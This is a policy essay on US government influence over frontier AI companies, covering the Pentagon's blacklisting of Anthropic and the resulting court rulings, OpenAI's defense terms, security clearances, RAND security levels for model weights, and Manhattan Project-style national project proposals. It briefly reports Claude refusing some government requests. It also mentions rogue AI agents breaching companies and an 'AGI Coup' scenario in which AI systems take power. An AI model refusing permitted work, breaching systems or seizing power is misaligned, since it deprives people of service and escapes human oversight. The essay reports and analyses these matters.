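The essay describes three stages on the way there. At first the government only seeks more information, through model tests, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. Then it attaches conditions, such as access to training runs or a say over models with dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. In the last stage the companies' work becomes part of the state's operations. They develop classified models in secure facilities, come to rely on defense and intelligence purchases, and get priority for chips and power, while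 the government directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalization would become a serious option only if these measures disappointed officials or a crisis occurred.

The main reason to expect this model is that a government takeover would be so cumbersome. It would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution, and it would have to deal with the companies' existing cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also stays private, but officials join its management within about a year of the first big contracts. The defense-industry model would leave the executives in charge of their own firm.

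The comparison with arms makers is weakest on revenue. The Cairo Review puts dependence on defense purchases in its third stage, but a company with commercial customers worldwide may never depend on military sales. In that case, a government would have to threaten something other than the company's revenue to control it.

Contractors can also gain influence over the government. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* finds that industry leaders have a growing role in setting policy on how the government buys, tests and oversees technologies in which they have a financial stake. OpenBrain benefits from similar influence when technology executives persuade the president not to nationalize it. Officials who rely on an industry for both products and advice may find it hard to tell when the advice is self-serving.

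### Anthropic's two limits

The Cairo Review predicts that once military operations depend on AI models, the state will demand guaranteed access to them and the right to override the developer's restrictions. The Pentagon had already made much the same demand of Anthropic.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department that July. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department accepted limits at the time on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic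 agreed to drop every restriction except those two, according to its later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes.

Amodei defended one limit on practical grounds, saying that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. The other limit concerned Americans' privacy. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes operational decisions, and argued that his exceptions covered broad areas of use rather than particular operations, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports.

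### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth published a memo saying that the department would contract only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. On February 24, he gave Amodei until February 27 to accept. According to Warren's letter, if Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the DPA.

A government uses the DPA to get something it badly needs, and it declares a supply chain risk to get rid of something it considers dangerous. Hegseth was prepared to treat Claude as either one. Both threats make sense as ways to pressure a company, but it is difficult to see how both could follow from an assessment of the model.

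Anthropic refused on February 26. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the next day, hours after the government announced the blacklisting, according to Kahn's *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (2026). The formal steps took another week. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the later court opinion, dates Hegseth's determination to March 3 and the email notifying Anthropic to March 4. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

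The label had traditionally applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. It ended Anthropic's military business and barred other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that this has cost it billions of dollars in business. No court has confirmed the figure, but even a fraction of it would exceed the value of the contract. The government's leverage came less from the contract than from its influence over what thousands of other companies could buy.

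Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon issued two designations under different laws. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, winning one case and losing the other.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defense procurement law that narrowly defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment and acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. She saw no real grounds to believe the company would sabotage its own model.

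On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. It rests on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on procurement security that covers "any person" able to disrupt or manipulate a technology the government uses. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that this broader wording covers even suppliers that mean no harm. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions, but in their view the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

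The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public views on AI safety. The department had skipped some procedural steps, but the majority considered this harmless because giving Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an ABC News story. The majority reads "manipulate" broadly, to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, which nearly every software company does when it issues an update. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands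 the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association, warns of growing uncertainty for all contractors.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Its supporters include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump took the government's side (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On November 18 the administration urged the full court to reject the petition, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still undecided at that point, and both rulings stood. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the appeals court's decision did not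 bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's argument deserves consideration. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the officials in charge but not Anthropic's executives, whom they never elected. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, the military's powers would depend on the consciences of a few executives, and the next one might have worse judgment than Amodei.

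Reliability was also a practical concern, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know its limits before a mission begins. According to the court record, Claude refused government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work, but a later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to the department's doubts.

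The same problem extends to contractors, because if a weapons maker builds its tools on Claude, Anthropic's restrictions apply to those tools. "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Michael asked on CNBC on November 20. But he described the restrictions as bans on battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader than the two limits in Anthropic's petition. Either he is right about the terms and Anthropic has understated the dispute, or the petition is right and the Pentagon gave up a great deal to avoid two fairly narrow exceptions.

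The appeal to lawful use is weakest on surveillance, because the law lets government agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that letting AI analyze enough of this data could amount to mass surveillance of Americans without breaking any law. The Pentagon can answer that Congress should close this gap, but until Congress does, a promise to obey the law doesn't address Anthropic's concern.

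On balance, the Pentagon had a good case for refusing to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, as any customer may, but a weaker one for labeling the company a security risk. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon had once accepted them and had another supplier within hours.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI agreed to the wording that Anthropic had refused, but kept some control over how its models are deployed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that the Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but only through the cloud and with safety software that OpenAI runs. OpenAI would not put its models on devices in the field, where they might guide autonomous weapons. It can also update its classifiers, programs that check how people are using a model, to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. As of early March, OpenAI had yet to build some of these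 systems, according to Fortune.

The contract language that OpenAI published forbids using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could presumably loosen this limit without asking OpenAI. The company's technical controls may therefore protect its principles better than the contract does. But those controls depend on OpenAI being able to change what the model will do for a military customer, and the appeals court's majority considered that ability a risk in Anthropic's case. OpenAI is safer than Anthropic mainly because the Pentagon is currently satisfied with it.

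### Scenarios in which the supplier delivers

In *AI 2027*, employees protest and competitors lobby, but OpenBrain, the leading AI company, accepts every new contract term the White House wants. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, the company goes to Washington to ask for help. In reality, Anthropic refused the government over an ordinary purchase, with no superhuman AI or stolen model involved. It did not back down, at a cost it estimates in the billions.

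The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it had OpenAI as an alternative. A government facing OpenBrain would be in a much worse position, since OpenBrain's nearest rivals start out three to nine months behind and fall further back. Excluding OpenBrain would give China the advantage. The DPA, Hegseth's other threat, would then look far more attractive, and the Cairo Review expects the state's attitude to harden once a model becomes indispensable. It is therefore most important to include a scene in which the company refuses the government when a scenario has one dominant company.

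*AI 2027* leaves out the courts on the grounds that they would be too slow or too deferential to the president. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the courts were less deferential than that, since one ruled against the government. They also acted quickly at first. Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction in late March, within weeks of the blacklisting, and PJ Media recalls that Anthropic appeared for a time to have stopped the Pentagon. A lasting decision took much longer. Lin ruled in August, five months after the blacklisting, and the appeals court ruled a month later. Anthropic was still seeking a rehearing in mid-November. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from its first added security terms to joint management with the government in eight months.

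## Security clearances and government protection of model weights

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain begins to lose its independence through security terms in its contract. Governments can easily gain influence over AI companies through security because the companies also want to stop Chinese spies from copying their best models, and intelligence agencies know more about spies than any company does. But protecting a secret requires deciding who may know it, and whoever decides gains considerable power over a company's hiring, research and sales.

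### From a spy scare to control over access

Together, the scenarios suggest a rough sequence, though none includes every step. First, someone steals a model or is rumored to have stolen one. The company can't work out how the spies got in, so it accepts help from the intelligence agencies. The agencies point out that good software doesn't stop a disloyal employee, so staff have to pass background checks. Sensitive work then moves into guarded buildings. By the end, officials keep the list of people who may see the model, and the company needs their permission to hire a researcher or show the model to a customer. OpenBrain gets as far as requiring clearances for everyone who works on its models, while Aschenbrenner expects the process to end in a government project.

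Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for the firm Gladstone AI, expect that if the United States does launch a national project, it will recognize the need abruptly. Officials would then have little time to think and would choose from whatever plans already existed. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, has sketched one such plan, a government program that guards model weights "like weapons designs or nuclear launch codes" and makes cleared engineers the gatekeepers. The site favors this program, which would provide jobs for its readers.

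The Fable 5 directive of June 2026 started with the last step, sorting a model's users by nationality, although no theft had come to light and nobody had vetted Anthropic's staff. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that the government justified the order by citing concern over "emerging and foundational technologies", a category from export-control law. Export law was probably the quickest tool available, since the clearance system doesn't normally cover a model that a company has trained with its own money.

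### How a clearance works

A personnel clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant for a job that requires a clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about addresses, employers, debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and an official weighs the results against thirteen guidelines, including one on foreign influence. A cleared person may still see a particular secret only if their job requires it, and the most sensitive intelligence, called Sensitive Compartmented Information, requires further approval.

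A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. To get one, it must be an American entity located in the United States and have a sponsor with classified work to offer. Its most senior managers need clearances of their own, and it must appoint people responsible for security. If it keeps classified material on its premises, it also needs rooms that meet government standards. A facility clearance doesn't guarantee good defenses against hackers. MITRE's *2025 FAST Study Report* (2026) recommends a more modern cybersecurity framework for the program that governs these clearances.

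All these rules protect classified information, which a commercial model usually isn't. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so weights that a company trains for its own customers don't qualify. The government can still require clearances through a contract, as the White House does with OpenBrain, or Congress can pass a special law, as it did for the design of nuclear weapons. Otherwise, a company falls under the clearance rules only if it seeks classified work.

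### Foreign staff and foreign investors

Only US citizens are eligible for a clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can get a Limited Access Authorization, but it covers only a specific project and doesn't allow access to anything classified above Secret. These limits could cripple an AI company, though they would only inconvenience a shipyard. A senior researcher at a leading American AI company told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at such companies were foreign-born and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals.

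That figure is one person's estimate from an interview. It also includes people who have since become American citizens, who can apply for clearances, though relatives in China would make the investigation harder. The citizenship rule would therefore exclude fewer people than the estimate suggests, but the estimate doesn't show how many fewer. Harris and Harris want to expand the Limited Access Authorization aggressively to vet and hire foreign talent. Unless the government also raised the authorization's classification limit, no foreign researcher could work on a project classified as Top Secret.

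Under the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence, a company seeking a facility clearance must declare any foreign holding of 5 percent or more of a class of its shares, as well as foreign directors, foreign debts and large foreign revenues. If officials think foreigners could influence the classified work, the company must limit that influence before it can get the clearance. If a small foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution excluding it from classified matters may be enough. If a foreign investor does have a seat, the company usually has to add American directors whom the government approves. A foreign owner with full control may have to hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens while keeping the profits.

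An AI company with a foreign state fund among its minority investors would probably face one of the milder remedies for foreign ownership, but even that could give officials a say over who sits on its board without the government buying shares. Google DeepMind has a further problem because its headquarters are in London, and an American facility clearance can't cover a British entity. Its researchers there would need some arrangement between the two governments.

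A company could instead put its classified work in a subsidiary with American staff. Zelikow and colleagues mention this option in their Hoover Institution agenda but warn that it would be costly and might fragment the company's management. The subsidiary would also do little to protect the model if the parent company's foreign and uncleared researchers had trained it.

### RAND's five security levels

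A company or government has to know which attackers it wants to stop before it decides who needs a clearance. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of protection, based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
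|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access; software that makes the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; vetting of investors; four independent layers of security |
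| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to Top Secret; eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. RAND describes what each level requires but doesn't say which level a given model needs. However, anyone who expects the strongest states to make a model their top target is in effect arguing for government involvement.

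The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that better interfaces could ease this disagreement by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

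An interface can't protect ideas, however. A later RAND study extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Current and former researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If they are right, the case for clearing many staff depends more on the need to protect ideas than weights, because a company can lock up the weights without background checks, but its researchers will still remember how the model works.

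The companies' security levels in 2026 are difficult to establish. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker can only give a personal estimate of which RAND level they meet, because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". One security expert told Harris and Harris that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that reaching it would take at least a year and a half to two years and a massive investment. On that estimate, a company that started when their report came out in April 2025 would reach SL4 in October 2026 at the earliest. SL5 is further off, and a former cyber operative described current computing clusters as "not even close to being close" to it.

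According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people, including decision-makers from AI companies and national security leaders, are working on a plan and a standard for SL5. The task force wants to keep SL5 possible for 2028 or 2029, so it has begun with buildings and hardware that take years to prepare. It hasn't settled how much the state must do. Its draft standard leaves open whether private vetting of staff is enough, or whether companies would need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers.

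### What Gladstone found and proposed

Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, researchers and executives at leading AI companies, constitutional lawyers, and executives of firms that build data centers. In November 2024 they toured an AI data center, which they valued at $2 billion, with former special forces operators. One operator thought an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The center's security lead said repairs would take at least six months, possibly a year. The Harrises learned that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

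A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the weights of the company's most valuable model undetected. He said that the company's security teams and managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. This finding is more useful than the report's best-known claim, a former defense official's assessment that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Readers can't check that assessment because most of the report's sources are anonymous and much of the detail is redacted. The public cases the report cites, such as a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, make the claim plausible but fall well short of proving it.

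They recommend that the government brief companies regularly on threats and that the NSA work directly with all of them on cybersecurity. Staff on a national project would answer detailed questions about their families and travel, accept monitoring of their communications, and hand over personal phones and laptops for inspection. Harris and Harris consider the ordinary Top Secret process too slow, and too careless with information that investigators could easily find. The government has been trying to speed it up for years. According to *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, an official progress report, the council in charge of a reform launched in 2018 made getting people into their jobs faster one of its four main goals in June 2025.

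Harris and Harris would have private firms do the checks and the government certify the results. An executive order would then let AI companies hire and fire people based on those results without fear of wrongful-termination suits. This would give officials much of the power of the clearance system even where nothing is formally classified. People who lose an ordinary clearance can usually appeal, but the proposal includes no appeal process.

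The vetting could also easily become discriminatory. Former intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that China puts pressure on people of Chinese ethnicity, including some US citizens, through relatives on the mainland. Harris and Harris acknowledge that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American technology and that vetting will face constitutional obstacles. But investigators who expect this kind of pressure may treat Chinese ancestry as evidence of a security risk, and the companies would lose people who had done nothing wrong.

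Much of the program Harris and Harris propose doesn't depend on a national project. They want excellent security around existing companies, domestic suppliers for data center parts, better intelligence on Chinese AI and efforts to slow it down. They also want officials to be able to talk directly to technical researchers, because some companies reportedly filter what the government hears. Only a national project would need its own chain of command for superintelligent systems, and they would combine such a project with offensive operations against adversaries from the first day. On their argument, even someone who rejects a national project would have to accept intelligence agencies working closely with private AI companies.

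### The Hoover proposal

Zelikow and colleagues also want a close partnership, but they worry more about what enemies could build than about what enemies could steal. To learn what enemies could build, governments would have to develop dangerous capabilities themselves, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens. Companies have no commercial reason to do this and lack the secret intelligence it requires, while governments lack the money, staff and experience to match the companies. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want private companies to do most of the work, with a public institution that can operate inside the companies, protect their intellectual property and keep its distance from regulators.

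They call this defensive work a "base camp" and leave open whether governments should go on to pursue AGI. They argue that the partnership shouldn't rely too heavily on nationalization or "blunt coercion", although they think existing law would allow some compulsion. Instead, companies that perform well should be able to flourish. Long contracts would give companies a reason to invest, and in return they would not be allowed to use government support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. Governments would contribute their experience in vetting people, protecting data and catching spies.

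The two proposals differ most on foreigners. Harris and Harris treat foreign staff largely as a security risk, while accepting that the country can't do without them. Zelikow and colleagues see them as a reason to run the whole effort with allies, because enough researchers have to believe that their work makes many countries safer. They want to build on the partnership between the US and UK AI safety institutes, and they warn that US arms-export rules will obstruct multinational work. The Fable 5 directive took the opposite approach to Zelikow and colleagues.

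### What secrecy costs

RAND expects even SL4 to compromise productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. Harris and Harris concede that their measures would slow research and frustrate researchers, and that some people used to life in San Francisco might refuse to move to a remote, guarded site. A company that accepted these drawbacks alone would face the problem that led Amodei to ask for a law. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expect little punishment for bad security but would lose everything by falling behind in the race to AGI, though he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

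Strict vetting can also cause the kind of leak it is meant to prevent. Researchers who fail a check or refuse phone searches can take their knowledge to a competitor or another country. Scientists at wartime Los Alamos put up with similar secrecy, but AI researchers have many other potential employers.

The loss of outside scrutiny may be the most serious drawback. Academics, journalists and independent testers can't examine a model they aren't allowed to see. Harris and Harris complain that some companies forbid researchers to share their concerns with the government, but secrecy laws could give those companies a legal reason to keep researchers quiet. An employee who leaked classified evidence of a dangerous model could go to prison. Perfect security would also have prevented the leak that led to OpenBrain's Oversight Committee.

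### The case for paying the price

Harris and Harris reply that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures its companies, because China can copy whatever those companies discover. This is their best argument for accepting slower research, but it is overstated. It depends on their unproven claim about Chinese penetration, and a thief still needs enough chips to use a stolen model. They acknowledge that the country with more computing power could get better results from the same weights.

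They are also less worried about losing staff. They argue that many researchers regard superintelligence as a calling and would rather accept surveillance and a remote site than be left behind. That may well be true of those who pass the checks, but willingness doesn't help a foreign researcher who can't get a clearance. A more practical suggestion is for the government to subsidize tools that make highly secure work less tedious.

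The task force's draft standard offers a partial compromise. Its security architecture puts the systems that handle the weights in separate enclaves, while other research, some of it at remote work locations, continues on a wider secure network. The strictest controls would apply to fewer systems. This should protect the weights better than it protects ideas, which researchers on the wider network would still have to discuss.

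In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help less well-resourced attackers, which is a reason for high security that doesn't depend on a race with China. If criminals soon have abilities that only states have today, SL3 may no longer be enough to stop even them.

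Harris and Harris recommend whistleblower protections, a duty to report problems, and overseers who talk constantly to the technical researchers. These measures would make it harder for managers to hide a dangerous model from the government. They would do much less to show the public whether the government was using its powers well, which was the difficulty with Fable 5. Harris and Harris want a national project to answer to elected representatives, but they leave its designers to work out how.

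## The Manhattan Project comparison and a single national project

People who want or expect a single national effort to build AGI usually name it after the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. According to Harris and Harris, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner brought it to a wide audience in June 2024. Private companies and universities did most of the work on the bomb, so the comparison can support proposals as different as a large government purchase order and a guarded laboratory run by a general. The name, however, makes it sound as if the government would do the work itself.

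### How the army, the companies and the universities built the bomb

The government started slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and officials formed a committee. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding, about $135,000 in today's money. A full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The army took charge in the summer of 1942 and put Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers in command that September. Groves quickly obtained the highest priority rating for scarce materials.

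Groves hired private firms to build and run the plants. Du Pont built and ran the reactors that produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a Kodak subsidiary ran one uranium plant and Union Carbide ran another. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making.

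The Manhattan Project didn't nationalize an industry, since no atomic bomb industry existed. Du Pont and Union Carbide stayed private and went on selling their other products. A normal supplier owns its factory, can look for other customers and often keeps the rights to its designs. But Groves's contractors worked in government-owned plants with government-owned material, and the army decided what each of them could know. Du Pont accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and gave up any claim to patents. Under the IAPS classification, this arrangement is closest to a government lab, a category that also includes Lawrence Livermore.

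Congress made the arrangement permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act gave the government sole ownership of fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret by law, regardless of who discovered it. The commission still hired companies and universities to run its sites, and in 1954 Congress let private firms own reactors.

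If the government copied the Manhattan Project faithfully for AI, it would own the data centers and the model weights, hire a company such as OpenAI to run them, and forbid everyone else to train a comparable model. Few of the proposals called a "Manhattan Project" for AI go that far.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time he published his essay, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He therefore had a financial interest in rapid progress, though an investor would not obviously profit from a state project that absorbed the best companies.

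He offers a prediction rather than a recommendation, although he plainly thinks the government has to step in. In his scenario, AI progress shocks the public year after year. Then a model demonstrates a frightening ability, perhaps by helping amateurs make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own, or it emerges that Chinese spies have infiltrated the companies. Around 2026 or 2027, officials start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and by 2027 or 2028 it has one. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic allies join in.

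Aschenbrenner expects "a more suave orchestration" than literal nationalization, though he doesn't rule nationalization out. The AI companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. He predicts that the leading companies will merge "voluntarily", a word he himself puts in quotation marks.

The essay makes four main arguments for the project. The first concerns espionage. He doubts that any private company can withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its weights. He also wants a proper chain of command. He compares superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to a nuclear arsenal and thinks a chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government. He argues that elections, courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for centuries, while the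 special boards of AI companies failed their first test. This is presumably a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

His third argument is that competing companies can't slow down when a model shows signs of danger, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. He considers ordinary regulation too slow when the situation might change every week. Finally, he thinks only a government could bring allies together and stop hostile states and terrorists from building their own superintelligence.

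Something like the scare Aschenbrenner predicted came in the summer of 2026, when rogue AI agents breached several companies. But by the end of September, the government had responded mainly with a voluntary testing framework and a voluntary accord, and the AI companies remained separate and private. This suggests that a scare can lead to something much weaker than a merger, though it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, whose deadline runs to 2028.

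### The official versions

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea five months after Aschenbrenner, in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the recommendation, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give the top priority rating, DX, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

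Both measures would help companies build faster without putting the government in charge of them. Commissioner Michael Kuiken confirmed this reading in an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program "were all contracts with industry".

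Kuiken is right about who did the work on the bomb but leaves out who owned the results. If the government bought AGI on ordinary commercial terms, the company could keep its own copy of the model and sell access to it. The Commission's word "acquiring" suggests that the government would also get a copy, and Kuiken told Axios that he would rather the US government had the capability than China's. Having a copy would satisfy the second IAPS test for a government-led project. The recommendation does not specify who decides when training starts and stops, which is the first test.

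The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the president, gives more detail on how a national project could be organized. It proposes a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region. The president's AI czar would oversee the cluster and a general would lead it, an arrangement modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the program that sped up Covid vaccine production. The base would give officials easy access to the system, and military engineers and quick permits would speed up construction.

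This sounds much like Groves's project, except that SCSP wants several "Manhattan-styled" programs at once. The original also tried several methods at the same time, including both plutonium and enriched uranium as routes to a bomb, but Groves commanded all of them and could move people and money between them. The memo instead proposes a steering committee that would report to the president for six months. It treats nationalization as unsettled and gives it a single bullet point, which asks the president to clarify the roles of government and industry. It does not specify who would own the AGI in the general's cluster.

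The comparison became official language under President Trump. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, spoke of a second Manhattan Project in 2025, and in November of that year Trump signed an executive order on the Genesis Mission that likened its urgency and ambition to the original's. The order tells Wright's department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, with private companies as partners. Genesis is a large science program, and the companies don't have to merge, hand over their models or stop training their own.

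### RAND's eight futures

A proposal for one national project assumes that the United States would be better off if fewer actors built AGI. Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND examine this assumption most directly in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), which describes eight futures sorted by how centralized AGI development is and who gains power from it. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after interviewing 26 experts. They chose the futures for their impact rather than their likelihood and warn that none is a prediction.

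| Future | Development | Outcome | Role of the AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | United States and allies gain | Companies in several countries build AGI, and American ones adopt it fastest |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | US adversaries gain | Only large firms and states can afford to build AGI |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Both sides lose power | Companies rush to use AGI to keep up with competitors |
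| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Governments restrict AGI by treaty | None described |
| The New '90s | One actor | United States gains | Companies build AGI with the government, which takes direct control |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | China gains | None described |
| The AGI Coup | One actor | AI systems take power | A few rich companies dominate development |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor | China threatens or uses force | None described |

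"Centralized" here means that one actor, or a small coalition, leads the development of AGI, whether that actor is a state or a company. In The New '90s, the leader is the United States, which directly controls AI development. Pavel and colleagues also classify The AGI Coup as centralized, although in that scenario a few private companies race one another and no government controls them. Cold War 2 counts as decentralized because the United States and China both build AGI, and it would still count as decentralized if each country had merged all its companies into one national project.

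The eight futures don't show whether a national project would be better than private competition. That would require comparing two futures with the same American lead, one with AI development under state control and the other with it in private hands. Pavel and colleagues list the relationship between government and industry among the variables they consider where it is especially important. But it isn't one of their two axes, and three of the eight futures describe no role for AI companies.

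Of the scenarios, The New '90s most resembles a successful Manhattan Project. American companies build AGI in an "unprecedentedly close partnership" with the government. AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them, so the government decides to control development directly and keep the technology from spreading widely. Foreign rivals fall more than a year behind. The economy booms, and the government decides who else may share the benefits.

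Pavel and colleagues don't explain how the government gets from partnership to direct control. The scenario mentions neither a contract nor a law, and no company objects. Companies large and small still develop AGI in the new data centers, which is hard to reconcile with government control of development. The scenario also assumes that someone has solved the technical problem of making AGI safe. In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues cite The New '90s as an example of close partnership. They also report the experts' view that governing AGI requires balanced cooperation between states and corporations, which a government with direct control would not need.

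In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that only states and large firms can develop it. China and the United States try to deny each other research and chips, deploy AI in drones, submarines and cyber operations, and compete to make other countries dependent on their systems. The story presents the two countries as making all the choices. It leaves out the possibility that an American company would want to sell to China, or would refuse military work, as Anthropic partly did in 2026.

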